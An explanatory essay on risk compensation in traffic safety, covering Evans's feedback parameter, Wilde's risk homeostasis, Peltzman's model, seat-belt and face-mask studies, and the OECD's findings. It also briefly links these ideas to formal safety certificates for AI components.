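# When people change their behaviour in response to safety measures, and whether formal safety certificates for AI meet the conditions

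## What it means to offset a safety measure

People often change their behaviour once a safety measure protects them, and the change can offset some of the protection. Researchers have studied this mostly on the road, where drivers choose their own speed and following distance and governments record deaths. In an early example, Gibson and Crooks (1938) remarked in a footnote to *A theoretical field-analysis of automobile driving* that more efficient brakes would not in themselves make driving any safer. They reasoned that better brakes shorten the distance a car needs to stop, but the driver soon learns the new distance and keeps the safe road ahead in the same proportion to it. For example, a driver might like 60 metres of clear road when the car needs 30 to stop. If new brakes cut the stopping distance to 20 metres, the driver settles for 40 metres of clear road, which is still twice the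 stopping distance.

Whether drivers hold that ratio constant is an empirical question. The statistician R. J. Smeed agreed in 1949 that drivers would nearly always respond somewhat in this way, but he saw no reason why the response should always bring back exactly the old number of accidents.

### Evans's equation

The dispute needs two quantities. The engineering effect is the reduction in harm to expect if nobody changes their behaviour. The realised effect is the reduction that occurs once people have responded. Forecasts often stop at the engineering effect; Issues in Science and Technology's *Auto Safety and Human Adaptation* gives the example of anti-lock brakes, which keep the wheels from locking under hard braking and whose early forecasts took no account of drivers adapting. The traffic-safety researcher Leonard Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, connected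 the two quantities with a single number, the feedback parameter f:

realised effect = (1 + f) × engineering effect

Evans gives the example of a redesigned guardrail that engineers expect to cut deaths by 10% among drivers who hit it. If deaths fall by only 6%, then 6 = (1 + f) × 10, so f is −0.4, which means the drivers' response has cancelled 40% of the expected gain. Evans sorted the results he found in the literature into five ranges.

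- With f above 0, people end up safer than the engineers expected. After the United States imposed a 55 mph limit in 1974, casualty rates also fell on roads that the change did not affect, though so much else happened that year that Evans would not confidently credit the limit.
- With f at 0, the gain is as expected, and Evans thought values very close to this likely where most drivers do not know about the measure, as with protective beams inside car doors.
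- With f between −1 and 0, there is a partial offset. In one experiment drivers waited to cross in front of an oncoming car; a livelier engine gave them an extra 0.50 seconds of margin, and they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, which used up about three quarters of it.
- With f at −1, nothing is left of the gain. Evans put driver education and compulsory vehicle inspection here, because many studies had looked for a benefit and found no sign of one.
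- With f below −1, the measure does harm. In a five-year American count, cars struck about twice as many pedestrians at painted crosswalks as at unpainted ones, relative to the number of people crossing.

Driver education doesn't quite fit that list. If the lessons never made anyone safer, there was no gain to offset, and f is undefined because the engineering effect is zero.

The same equation covers changes expected to reduce safety. A driver in a collision between two small cars was 2.35 times as likely to die or be seriously injured as one in a collision between two large cars. Yet relative to the number of cars registered, and after correcting for drivers' ages, collisions between small cars produced 30% fewer casualties than collisions between large cars. In the equation, these figures correspond roughly to an engineering effect of −135% and a realised effect of +30%, so f is about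 −1.2. Evans attributed this mainly to drivers responding to how small cars handle and sound, but acknowledged that people who like speed may choose bigger cars.

These numbers are more precise than the evidence usually permits. Evans thought most studies were too uncertain to support more than a range. The value of f also isn't fixed for a given device. *Mitigating undesirable emergent behavior* describes drivers who began speeding when a lane-keeping system gave them guidance through the steering wheel, and so lost the safety benefit it had provided at a fixed speed.

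*Mitigating undesirable emergent behavior arising between driver and semi-automated vehicle* (2020) reports that when the designers weakened the guidance above the speed limit, drivers settled at around the limit. Drivers' response to the same technology therefore depended on how it was set up.

### Neighbouring terms

A commuter might stay two seconds behind the car in front on wet mornings, then only one and a half seconds behind once she has a new car with anti-lock brakes. This kind of change in driving has several names, which differ mostly in the reason they imply for it.

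Whatever her reasons, this is behavioural adaptation, a change in behaviour that follows a safety measure and that its designers did not intend. The term also covers people becoming more careful. Evans suggests, for instance, that fastening a seat belt may remind a driver that crashes happen. In a review of the field, *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, Vrolix (2006) uses a similarly broad definition from the OECD but notes that researchers mostly focus on harmful changes.

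If the commuter drives closer to the car ahead because the brakes make her feel safer, her response is risk compensation. One account of how far people compensate is Gerald Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, which holds that they adjust their behaviour until the safety gain has disappeared.

Economists tend to call such offsetting the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman, who studied the American car-safety rules of the 1960s. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) argued that regulation had made accidents less damaging and so led drivers to respond in offsetting ways. On this account, our commuter was already accepting some danger to save time. The brakes let her save time with less danger, so she chooses to save more. In Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, the economist David Henderson stresses that the effect implies some offset, but not necessarily a complete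 one. He also points out that the minutes saved are a benefit, which a count of deaths leaves out. In his own example, less protection led to more caution. When his daughter unbuckled to fetch a book from the back of the car, he slowed from between 65 and 70 mph to 55.

Peltzman's model also gives a rough idea of how much behaviour has to change to offset a safety measure. As Vrolix describes it, the risk of death rises in a straight line with "driving intensity", meaning speed, thrills and recklessness, and a safety device makes the line less steep. Suppose the line starts at zero and an airbag cuts the risk by 25% at any given intensity. If drivers then raise their intensity by 10%, the risk is 0.75 × 1.1, or 82.5% of what it was. The realised effect is a 17.5% reduction, so f is −0.3. Drivers would have to raise their intensity by a third to cancel the airbag's effect entirely. If a device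 cut the risk by only 5%, an increase of just over 5% would cancel it.

Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else bears the loss. It applies if the commuter follows other cars closely because an insurer will pay for the damage and cannot see how she drives. She might do the same with the old brakes, so moral hazard can occur without a safety measure.

Complacency is different again, because the driver does not decide to take a risk. After months in which the brakes have always held, she watches the road ahead less closely and does not notice the gap shrinking.

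An observer at the roadside would see the same loss of half a second in every case. Evans objected to the term "risk compensation" because it names an explanation when only a response has been observed. That seems right as a point about evidence, but the explanations still matter to anyone who wants to do something about the lost half second. A larger excess on the insurance policy might remove moral hazard, but there is little reason to expect it to help a driver whose attention has drifted.

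### Why f is hard to measure

Calculating f requires the engineering effect, which nobody can observe directly once people have started to respond. Any error in estimating that effect therefore causes an error in f. If the guardrail's true engineering effect was 8% rather than 10%, the same 6% fall in deaths gives an f of −0.25. If it was 6%, there was no offset and the 10% forecast was too high.

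Peltzman faced a version of this problem when he estimated what the death rate would have been without the 1960s rules and compared it with the actual one. He found no benefit. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed his equations for deaths over time and found them too unstable for prediction. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the basic model with richer data and found little or no offset. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some, but the engineering effects appeared to be much larger. Peltzman himself, in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, calls the original work "primitive" and says the debate continues over the size of the response in specific cases.

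Estimating f is also difficult because drivers choose their cars. If careful people buy the safer model, its good record partly reflects its owners, and f looks higher than it is. If risky people buy it, f looks lower than it is. German insurers found higher crash rates among cars with anti-lock brakes than among similar cars without them, and Evans mentions riskier buyers as a possible reason. A study of Munich taxis avoided this problem by randomly assigning drivers to cars with or without the brakes, and found no net change in the number of crashes. But the crashes that the brakes seemed to cause were milder than those they prevented, so Evans concluded that harm had probably fallen, though by less than expected.

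Random assignment is rare, and most studies rely on police reports of crashes. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, argue that the offset cannot be measured from such reports. The chance of dying on the road is the chance of crashing multiplied by the chance of dying in a crash, and crash reports contain information only about the second. Suppose belts halve the chance of dying in a crash and belted drivers crash 20% more often. Their overall risk is 0.5 × 1.2, or 60% of what it was, so f is −0.2. The crash reports would still show a 50% benefit. They also argue that test tracks do not solve this, because drivers there do not face the ordinary dangers and costs of driving.

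Maheshri and Winston report that seat belts reduce deaths by 40% to 60% according to crash tests and crash files, but by about 10% according to studies of whole populations. They concede that the studies estimate different things, so the gap is a poor measure of how drivers changed their behaviour. Attributing the whole gap to behaviour would give an f of about −0.8, whereas Evans, who allowed for which drivers the belt laws had persuaded to buckle up, placed f for belts between −0.1 and 0.2.

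Estimates for newer technology are still unsettled. A conference draft of *AI at the Wheel* estimated that driver-assistance systems cut all accidents by over 50%. The published version (Maheshri, Winston and Wu, 2026) put the figure at 11% to 14%, so an f calculated from the draft would have been badly wrong.

The value of f also depends on whose harm is counted. A driver who feels protected may shift some of the danger to people outside the car. Vrolix describes a study of the British seat-belt law of 1983 in which Harvey and Durbin estimated 23% fewer casualties among car drivers, but 7.8% more deaths among pedestrians and 13.4% more among cyclists. They were careful to say that other factors might have contributed. Suppose engineers expect a measure to save 200 car occupants a year, but it saves 180 and 30 more pedestrians die. Then f is −0.1 for occupants alone and −0.25 for everyone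 on the road.

The size of the offset also depends on what the harm is divided by. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports an official estimate of 36,640 American traffic deaths in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million vehicle miles. With a population of roughly 340 million, that is also about 11 deaths per 100,000 people. These two rates can change by different amounts. If safer cars cut the risk per mile by 10% and people respond by driving 10% further, the risk per person falls by only 1%, so f is 0 when measured by the mile and −0.9 when measured by the person. Both measures are valid, but the rate per mile describes how safely people drive, while the rate per person also reflects how much they drive. The choice made a large difference in the crosswalk study. Cars hit 177 pedestrians at the painted crossings and 31 at the unpainted ones, nearly six to one,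 but more people used the painted crossings, and the ratio per pedestrian was about two to one.

A formal safety certificate for an AI component is a machine-checkable proof that the component satisfies a stated property whenever stated assumptions hold. When a component is sold with a certificate, the people around it may test it less, watch it less or give it harder work. If the proof assumes that they will keep taking care, their response can reduce the certificate's actual effect on safety, even if the proof contains no errors.

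## Full restoration of risk or partial offset

Few researchers deny that people offset some of a safety gain by taking more risk, but they disagree about how much. The psychologist Gerald Wilde took the most extreme position, that in the long run people offset all of it. Wilde (1982), in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, concluded that a population's accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk its members are willing to accept. Peltzman and the economists who followed him left the amount open, so on their view researchers have to measure it for each device.

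### Wilde's theory

Wilde illustrated the theory with a hypothetical new brand of cigarette that causes half as many deaths per cigarette as today's and is otherwise identical. In the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011), he argued that smokers who care about their health as much as before will smoke twice as many. He also argued that some smokers will decide not to quit and some non-smokers will start because the brand is safer, so deaths from smoking will rise. But people will then cut down on other unhealthy habits that they enjoy less, he argued, and total deaths from lifestyle will stay about the same.

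In Wilde's theory, drivers regulate risk much as a thermostat regulates temperature. A driver compares the risk she perceives with her target risk, the level she is willing to accept. If the road seems safer than that, she drives faster or further, and if it seems more dangerous, she takes more care. Everyone's choices together produce the year's accidents, which in turn affect how dangerous drivers think the roads are. Wilde concluded that a new safety device disturbs this process for a while, but that the accident rate returns to its old level unless the target risk has changed, though critics have objected to every step of this argument.

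The theory depends on people having a target level of risk. Wilde defined this as the level at which the benefits of driving, as the driver sees them, most exceed the drawbacks, so it changes with the driver's circumstances and even from moment to moment. He did not mean that drivers enjoy danger. Evans, in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, thought it more plausible that most drivers want as little risk as possible most of the time. He pointed out that some people occasionally seek out pain, but nobody concludes that everyone has a desired level of pain. This doesn't quite answer Wilde, since someone who dislikes risk still accepts some of it to get to work.

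Measurement is a bigger problem. Adams, in *Risk homeostasis and the purpose of safety regulation*, called the theory plausible but untestable, partly because nobody can measure a target level of risk. Wilde's evidence for targets was indirect. If people weigh costs against benefits, rewarding them for avoiding accidents should lower their target. He cited a review of over 120 evaluations of workplace programmes, in which incentives and recognition generally worked better than engineering improvements. He conceded that workers sometimes hide minor accidents to keep a reward. But incentives should work under almost any theory of behaviour, including one in which better machinery also saves lives.

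People must also perceive the actual risk, at least roughly. A thermostat sends the furnace a signal, but O'Neill and Williams, in *Risk homeostasis hypothesis*, could find no plausible signal that would tell individual drivers to take more risk or less, and they doubted that motorists study the annual statistics. The rarity of crashes makes this a serious objection. At the current American rate of about 11 road deaths a year for every 100,000 people, someone with 500 acquaintances can expect one of them to die on the road about every 18 years. If the rate halved, it would be about every 36 years, and she would probably never notice the difference. Near misses and minor bumps are more common, but she can learn little from them about how well her car would protect her in a serious crash.

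Wilde replied that even slow, coarse feedback can keep the average accident rate at its target. In a house with an insensitive thermometer, the temperature swings widely but still averages the setting on the dial. The average would shift only if the thermometer always read too high or too low. Similarly, only people who consistently misjudge risk could keep the accident rate away from its target. This is a large concession, because a driver who almost never meets a danger has little chance to correct a mistaken belief about it, and the error could last for decades.

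The next requirement is that people can adjust. Evans pointed out that crashes are far more likely at intersections than between them. Most drivers know this but can do little to even out the risk, just as a pilot cannot make landing as safe as cruising. Wilde could accept that, because his claim is about averages over time. He also allowed for many kinds of adjustment, such as driving more, driving faster, or changing some other habit, as in the cigarette example. *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, by Wilde, Robertson and Pless, adds in its case for the theory that when engineers make one location safer, accidents may increase at another. All this makes the theory very hard to refute. A researcher who finds that a junction has become safer still has to look everywhere else that people might be taking more risk, and as Adams observed, no index of accident losses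 covers everything.

Finally, people have to keep adjusting their behaviour until perceived risk matches target risk. O'Neill and Williams thought this absurd in the case of airbags. A driver whose new car has an airbag could return to her old risk of injury only by driving recklessly enough to crash more often. More crashes would also mean more repair bills, which the airbag doesn't reduce, so she has a reason to stop adjusting before her risk of injury is back to its old level.

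Wilde defined the target as the level of risk at which net benefit is greatest. A device that changes how fast a driver can go at a given risk may well change the target too. Wilde claimed full restoration only for measures that leave the target unchanged, but his theory gives no way to tell in advance which measures those are.

### Sweden's switch and the death rate per person

When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, deaths and injuries fell sharply at once, then returned to their previous levels over about a year, as Vrolix describes. Based on the engineering alone, one would have expected more crashes, at least until drivers got used to the change. Iceland made the same switch, with a similar result. Wilde's explanation was that drivers overestimated the danger and took extra care, then relaxed as they found the roads safer than they had feared.

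That explanation is believable, and the Swedish case is good evidence that people respond to the risk they perceive, but it is no evidence that they restore risk in full. Once Swedes were used to driving on the right, the roads themselves were about as dangerous as before. Accidents would therefore have returned to the old level whether drivers normally offset all of a safety change, half of it or none. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers need a measure that keeps making the road itself safer after people are used to it.

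A century of better cars and roads fits that description, and Wilde relied heavily on this example. By his account, American road deaths per kilometre driven fell by a factor of about nine between 1927 and 1987, while deaths per 100,000 inhabitants showed no clear trend. People had apparently used the extra safety to travel more. O'Neill and Williams replied that the rate per inhabitant fell by 26% between 1966 and 1987, and by another 18% by 1998. The two claims are compatible, because a rate can end a sixty-year period near where it began and still have fallen over the last twenty years.

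Since then the evidence has moved further against Wilde. In 1966 about 26 of every 100,000 Americans died on the road. The official estimate for 2025 works out at about 11, so the risk per person has fallen by nearly 60%.

Wilde could answer that Americans now accept less risk than they did in 1966. He had explained shorter-term changes in a similar way. *Risk homeostasis theory and its promise for improved safety* showed that road deaths per head in seven nations varied with the state of the economy, and Wilde took this to mean that people accept more risk when driving brings them more benefit. That may well be true, but people without jobs also have fewer places to drive to, which would reduce deaths even if nobody had a target level of risk. And since nobody can measure the target separately from the death rate, a defender of the theory can explain any fall in deaths by saying that the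 target fell.

It is also unclear which rate is supposed to stay constant. Wilde applied the theory both to accidents per hour on the road and to accidents per head of population each year. If people double the hours they spend in their cars, the two rates cannot both stay the same. The hourly version fits the evidence particularly badly. According to Evans, American deaths per mile were more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988. For deaths per hour to have stayed constant, average speeds would have had to rise more than tenfold.

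Evidence from outside road safety is scarcer, but it raises the same doubt. Wilde cited a study in which childproof caps failed to reduce poisonings. O'Neill and Williams cited several in which the caps did reduce them, along with an official American estimate that child-resistant packaging had prevented more than 700 child deaths from poisoning by aspirin and prescription drugs.

### Peltzman's model and its critics

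In Peltzman's model, a safety device reduces the risk that comes with a given intensity of driving, so a driver drives more intensely, much as she might buy more petrol if it got cheaper. The model does not assume that she aims for a fixed level of risk. Her income also affects her choice. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, explains that the demand for risk in Peltzman's model depends on both the desire to earn more and what drivers expect a crash to cost them.

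The model does not determine the size of the offset, so the finding that it was nearly complete came from the data. Peltzman used American accident figures for 1947 to 1972 and projected deaths without the rules, allowing for income, alcohol, speed, the cost of accidents and the number of young drivers. He found no overall fall in deaths, more accidents that only damaged property, and a shift in deaths from people in cars to pedestrians.

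Peltzman's result, even if it were correct, would not necessarily support Wilde, because that depends on which deaths failed to fall. Robertson describes Peltzman as concluding that extra deaths outside the car offset the lives saved inside it. In Chicago Booth Review, Peltzman recalls that there were more accidents but that they did less harm, so the number of drivers killed did not change. Suppose the first account is right, and the rules saved 100 people in cars while 100 more pedestrians died. Then f is −1 for all road users combined, but drivers themselves are safer than before. A driver with a fixed target risk would have taken more risk until that safety gain was gone.

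Death rates before and after 1966 are difficult to compare because the roads and the traffic were changing too. According to Vrolix, Crandall and Graham extended the data to 1981 and adjusted for the share of driving on rural roads and on motorways, the share of trucks in the traffic, and the average weight of cars. They found a smaller offset, which consisted of extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. These deaths were far fewer than the lives saved in cars.

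### A worked example of choosing a speed

A simple illustration with invented formulas shows what determines the size of the offset. The formulas can produce a partial offset, a full offset or an increase in risk.

A driver chooses a speed v for a regular trip. Her risk of a crash is r·v², where r depends on the car and the road. A crash would cause her a loss of L, so her expected loss is L·r·v². A new device halves r. If she keeps to her old speed, her risk falls by 50%, which is the engineering effect. Whether she does depends on how much she values speed.

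Suppose she only wants to save time. A trip takes half as long at twice the speed, so the time costs her w/v, where w depends on the distance and on how much she values an hour. She picks the speed that minimises

w/v + L·r·v²

which is the speed at which v³ = w/(2·L·r). When r halves, v³ doubles, and v rises by 26%. Her risk is now half of 1.26², or 79% of what it was. It has fallen by 21% instead of 50%, so f is about −0.59.

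Now suppose her gain from speed is logarithmic, b·ln v, where b is how much she cares about speed. She maximises b·ln v − L·r·v². At her best speed, her risk r·v² equals b/(2·L), which does not depend on r. If a safer car lowers r, she speeds up until her risk is back at b/(2·L), as Wilde predicted. If instead her gain is linear, g·v, her best speed is g/(2·L·r), so halving r doubles both her speed and her risk.

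For a driver who started at 80 km/h, the results are:

| What speed is worth to her | New speed | Change in risk | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved (cost w/v) | 101 km/h | −21% | −0.59 |
| Logarithmic gain (b·ln v) | 113 km/h | none | −1 |
| Linear gain (g·v) | 160 km/h | +100% | −3 |

The difference comes from how much she values going another 10% faster. With a logarithmic gain, another 10% is worth the same at any speed. If she only wants to save time, it is worth less the faster she already drives, because less travel time is left to save. With a linear gain, it is worth more the faster she drives, because 10% of a higher speed is a bigger increase. A perfectly sensible driver can therefore restore the full risk, but only if her gain from speed is logarithmic. Her target risk then stays fixed when the car improves, whereas in the other two cases the device changes it.

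In all three cases, a higher crash cost L makes her drive more slowly and lowers her risk. Wilde's evidence that incentives work is therefore compatible with a full offset, a partial one or an increase in risk.

The example also quantifies the benefit of driving faster, which a count of deaths leaves out. For the driver who wants to save time, a third of her combined loss initially comes from expected crashes and two thirds from travel time. Halving r would cut the combined loss by 17% if she kept her old speed, and cuts it by 21% when she speeds up. Her response makes the device more valuable to her, even though it uses up more than half of the safety gain. But if the device protects only people inside the car, and the risk to pedestrians also rises with the square of speed, driving 26% faster raises their risk by 59%.

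The economists Gossner and Picard (2005) gave a more general condition. A person takes less care after a safety measure if the measure lowers the marginal value of care, meaning the harm that a little more care would prevent. If a car halves the injuries in any crash, avoiding a crash spares the driver half as much harm, so she has less reason to slow down. A measure can also raise the marginal value of care. A reversing camera prevents collisions only if the driver looks at it, and it makes a glance behind the car more worthwhile. In the speed example, halving r halves the loss the driver avoids by driving 1 km/h slower, so under this condition she will speed up. The condition doesn't determine by how much, which still depends on what the speed is worth to her.

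Evans thought that economic models like this one offer some insight into partial offsets, but he doubted that drivers make such calculations. People who have just walked slowly to their cars are unlikely to start weighing seconds saved against the risk of death when they get in. In a survey in Kuwait one August, 30% of people in cars had no destination and were driving to stay cool. A drunk driver speeding on a Saturday night isn't trying to save three minutes. These are good reasons not to treat −0.59 as a forecast of how much real drivers offset, which has to be learned by observing them.

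### Seat-belt laws

Seat-belt laws are a better test than Sweden's switch. A law takes effect on a known date, and belts keep protecting people after they get used to wearing them. Researchers also know fairly well how much belts help in a crash. If Wilde was right, newly belted drivers should eventually have driven dangerously enough to cancel that protection.

One team watched drivers in Newfoundland before and after the province made seat belts compulsory, and compared them with drivers in Nova Scotia. The team recorded how fast drivers went, how closely they followed other vehicles, how much of a gap they left when turning, and what they did at yellow lights. None of these measures showed Newfoundland's drivers taking more risks after the law.

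A longer study in England compared drivers three to four months before the British seat belt law of 1983 with drivers a year later. The later drivers took sharp bends more slowly, the opposite of what risk compensation predicts. On straight two-lane roads, only women drove faster. Speeds on four-lane roads did not change, and neither did following distances. With this many comparisons, an isolated change in either direction could easily be due to chance. Roadside observers also cannot see whether people drive more often, or drive when they are tired or drunk.

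Counts of deaths and injuries reflect every kind of response, but also everything else that changed. Harvey and Durbin studied the British law using monthly counts of people killed or seriously injured from January 1969 to December 1984. They adjusted for the season, the price of petrol and the amount of car and bicycle traffic, then looked for a sudden change when the law took effect. They found the 23% fall in casualties among car drivers, but also the increases in pedestrian and cyclist deaths that they were reluctant to blame on the law.

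Others tried to test whether the law was responsible by comparing the vehicles it covered with those it did not. Adams found that after the law took effect, the vehicles it covered accounted for a larger share of fatal crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists. Shannon and Szatmari found that adjusting his figures for road type and victims' ages made no difference, but adjusting for the distance each type of vehicle had travelled removed part of the increase. Dulisse argued that both analyses included irrelevant data that hid some of the effect. According to Vrolix, Dulisse estimated that compensation raised injuries among pedestrians and cyclists by 7% to 13%. These differing results from the same British data suggest that the harm to others is plausible but not firmly established.

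American states passed belt laws at different times, so researchers could compare states with and without a law in the same year. William Evans (not Leonard Evans) and John Graham did this for all 50 states from 1975 to 1987, allowing for unemployment and the distance people drove. They estimated that the laws reduced deaths among car occupants by about 8%. That was close to what engineers had predicted, so they rejected risk homeostasis.

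They did find signs of compensation that harmed people outside cars. In states with secondary enforcement, where the police could fine someone for not wearing a belt only after stopping the car for another offence, deaths rose by 3.4% among motorcyclists, 8.7% among pedestrians and 14.3% among cyclists. These groups are much smaller than the group of people in cars. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 road deaths comprised 750 car occupants, 150 pedestrians, 80 motorcyclists and 20 cyclists. If these three increases and the percentage fall in car occupant deaths all applied, about 60 fewer people would die in cars and about 19 more would die outside them, so the response would cancel a little under a third of the gain.

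Increases this large are odd, though, under the weaker kind of law. Primary enforcement, which lets police stop a driver just for being unbelted, should get more people to wear belts. So if belts cause careless driving, the increases should be at least as large in states with primary enforcement. Without that comparison, something else about the states with secondary enforcement could be responsible.

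Most of the other studies Vrolix describes found some offset, but that part of her review was meant to summarise research in favour of it. In New Zealand, Garbacz used the share of people actually wearing belts, and found that the benefit across all road deaths was about half the benefit for people in cars. Asch and colleagues found fewer deaths per accident in New Jersey after its law, but more accidents, which is the pattern Peltzman recalls. Risa (2001) reported the most pessimistic result. In Norwegian counties where more people wore belts, more people were killed or injured, even among car drivers. His figures included slight injuries, so extra minor crashes would raise them too.

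Comparisons between places can mislead because dangerous roads may be the reason for a law. Calkins and Zlatoper (2001) found more deaths in American states with belt laws, using data for 1988 and 1997. States with bad records may have been quicker to pass strict laws, which would produce the same pattern even if belts changed nobody's driving. Cohen and Einav (2003) tried to deal with a similar problem, that people may buckle up because their roads are dangerous. Using belt-wearing rates from across the United States, they found that belts reduced deaths overall, though by less than the official estimate, and found no significant evidence that belts encouraged careless driving.

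The belt laws are strong evidence against full restoration of risk for people inside the car. Wilde cited work by Adams in which belt laws had not reduced death rates, but the later British and American estimates both show large gains. The harm to people outside the car is much less certain, and could range from nothing to enough to cancel a noticeable part of the benefit.

### Face masks

Researchers who study seat-belt laws have to infer how safe drivers think they are, but during the Covid-19 pandemic researchers could ask people directly about their perceived risk. In *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues (2023) tested for risk compensation by checking whether people stand closer to someone in a mask. They separately tested the mechanism behind risk homeostasis by checking whether people do so because they think they are less likely to catch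 the virus.

Their field experiment covered more than 4,500 encounters on the streets of Paris in 2021. A member of the team, with or without a surgical mask, stopped one metre from a pedestrian waiting at a red light and asked for directions. The pedestrian could then move closer or further away, and a second researcher noted the smallest distance between them. A third asked the pedestrian afterwards how likely it was that an infected stranger would have passed on the virus.

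Pedestrians came 1 to 4 cm closer when the stranger wore a mask. They were also 24 to 29 percentage points more likely to think the risk was low, and those who thought so because of the mask came an estimated 4 to 15 cm closer. Only about a quarter of pedestrians answered the question about risk, so the team filled in the missing answers statistically, but they reached the same conclusions using only the complete answers.

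In a laboratory, 64 people approached virtual characters until they felt they were at a suitable distance to talk. They stopped 12% to 18% closer to characters in masks. People whose view of the risk changed more also moved closer, and the predicted effect on distance was indistinguishable from zero for someone whose view did not change. This supports one part of Wilde's theory, that perceived risk drives the response.

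The same experiment gives some reason to doubt that people adjust until perceived risk is back at its target. After choosing their distances, participants rated the chance of infection from each character, and their ratings were 36% to 51% lower for characters in masks. If they made each rating at the distance they had chosen for that character, as the description suggests, they still felt much safer with masked characters after moving closer to them. Under full adjustment, the ratings would have been about the same with and without masks.

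Aranguren and colleagues also asked whether standing closer could cancel a mask's protection against infection. They chose assumptions that favoured a full offset, in which the mask only halved the risk and a person who already stood unusually close moved another 15 cm closer because of the mask. Those 15 cm would have to double the risk to cancel the protection, and in their model this never happened. The calculation does not estimate the real offset, because the curve relating distance to infection was assumed, but it does show that a full offset would require quite extreme conditions.

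Other experiments have had mixed results on whether masks bring people closer at all. *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Millest, Saeed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 47 papers and found no consistent evidence for or against risk compensation. In 10 of 13 laboratory experiments, people kept less distance when the other person wore a mask. Five of six field experiments showed no reduction in distance, though some results were mixed. The laboratory participants were in no danger of infection, so the field results are probably the better guide to what people do in the street. A smaller field study could easily have missed the 1 to 4 cm reduction found in Paris.

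In one laboratory experiment in the review, the researchers also measured how far apart people stood when masks were not an issue. People kept that ordinary distance from someone in a mask and stood further back from someone without one. So the mask removed the extra caution they showed towards an unmasked stranger, but did not make them bolder than usual. A comparison of only masked and unmasked encounters could not have separated these two explanations, because people would have stood closer to the masked person under both.

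## The OECD findings and Hedlund's four conditions

Governments had to decide which safety measures to pay for while researchers still argued about how much of the gain people offset. In Britain, John Adams of University College London, a leading supporter of Wilde's theory, campaigned against making drivers wear seat belts. According to Pfafferott's *Behavioural Adaptation to Vehicle Design*, he took his objections as far as the House of Commons. Adams expected belted drivers to feel safer and drive more dangerously around pedestrians and cyclists, whose extra casualties would soon cancel out the reduction among car occupants. Parliament passed the law but insisted on rigorous studies of its effects.

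Pfafferott, who worked at Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, says that the results two years later showed Adams's fears to be unfounded. This slightly oversimplifies the evidence, because Harvey and Durbin, who according to Vrolix also did their analysis at Parliament's request, found more deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, though they hesitated to blame the law. Adams hadn't abandoned his view either. In February 1987 the trade magazine Commercial Motor reported his suggestion, presumably not serious, that perhaps we should "pave the roads with ice, remove all rules and drive dangerous vehicles".

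According to Pfafferott, this controversy led the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly rich countries, to set up an expert group. Safety budgets are limited, and governments can spend them better if they know how drivers will respond. The group started work in September 1987 and published its findings in *Behavioural Adaptations to Changes in the Road Transport System* (1990), which covered roads, vehicles, education and enforcement.

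### What the group concluded

The group accepted that risk compensation happens but preferred the term "behavioural adaptation" to Wilde's vocabulary. Pfafferott describes it as an entirely neutral term for how drivers adjust after a safety measure. The group defined it broadly, as behaviour that follows a change to the road system and that those who initiated the change did not intend.

The OECD report's main conclusion was that adaptation generally reduces the safety gain from a measure but does not eliminate it. In Evans's terms, f usually lies between −1 and 0. Vrolix's review and Masliah's *A Primer on Risk Compensation* (2018) end with almost the same sentence, so counting them as independent confirmation would be a mistake.

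"Generally" leaves room for exceptions, and the group's verdicts on vehicle measures include some. Pfafferott reproduces six of them:

| Measure | Effect on safety | Evidence that drivers adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Crash-avoidance features in sporty cars | Negative, if any | Proven |
| Daytime running lights | Positive | Not proven |
| High-mounted brake lights | Positive | Suggested |
| Studded tyres | Positive | Proven |
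| Anti-lock brakes | Not proven | Proven |
| Seat belts | Positive | Not proven, but often suspected |

Studded tyres, which have metal pins to grip ice, are the clearest example of a partial offset. Drivers change their behaviour in response, but the tyres still make driving safer. Vrolix reports that a later study, Harless and Hoffer (2003), found stronger support for offsetting with studded tyres than with equipment that only makes injuries less severe.

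The group was sure that drivers changed their behaviour in response to anti-lock brakes, but not that the brakes had any safety benefit. Pfafferott cites a German study in which drivers with these brakes had somewhat more accidents than drivers without them who covered the same distance in similar conditions. This is apparently the Munich taxi experiment, which Evans summarised as showing no net change in crashes. Neither description shows that the brakes reduced accidents.

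The conclusion about seat belts has also held up fairly well. Later studies confirmed that belt laws protect people in cars, but researchers still disagree about the harm to people outside them. Pfafferott gives only the conclusions about the two kinds of lights, not the studies behind them, so those conclusions deserve less weight.

The case of sporty cars is harder to assess. Pfafferott describes a German survey that ranked 70 types of car by their share of accidents in North Rhine-Westphalia, adjusted for the average distance each type was driven. Fast, sporty cars with good brakes and handling ranked poorly, especially on rural roads, while many less powerful and less well-equipped cars ranked well. But, as with the German insurers' figures on anti-lock brakes, riskier drivers may have chosen the sporty cars.

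### Whose intentions count

Sporty cars also expose a weakness in the group's definition. A manufacturer that improves a car's brakes and advertises how quickly it corners presumably wants people to drive it quickly. Pfafferott mentions safety improvements that manufacturers make with higher speeds in mind. If the initiators of the change intended the fast driving, it isn't behavioural adaptation under the OECD definition, yet the group listed these cars as a proven case of it. One could reply that the safety engineers never intended it, but then somebody has to decide whether the intentions of the engineers, the marketing department or the regulator count.

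The same difficulty arises with roads. Two towns might widen identical streets, one to reduce crashes and the other to make journeys quicker. If drivers in both towns respond by going 10 km/h faster, only the first town has a case of behavioural adaptation.

Evans's f avoids this problem because it does not depend on anyone's intentions. However, f is undefined for a speed hump, because a hump does nothing for safety unless drivers slow down. The OECD definition is more useful here, since slowing down at the hump is what the designers intended, and speeding to the next hump to make up time is adaptation.

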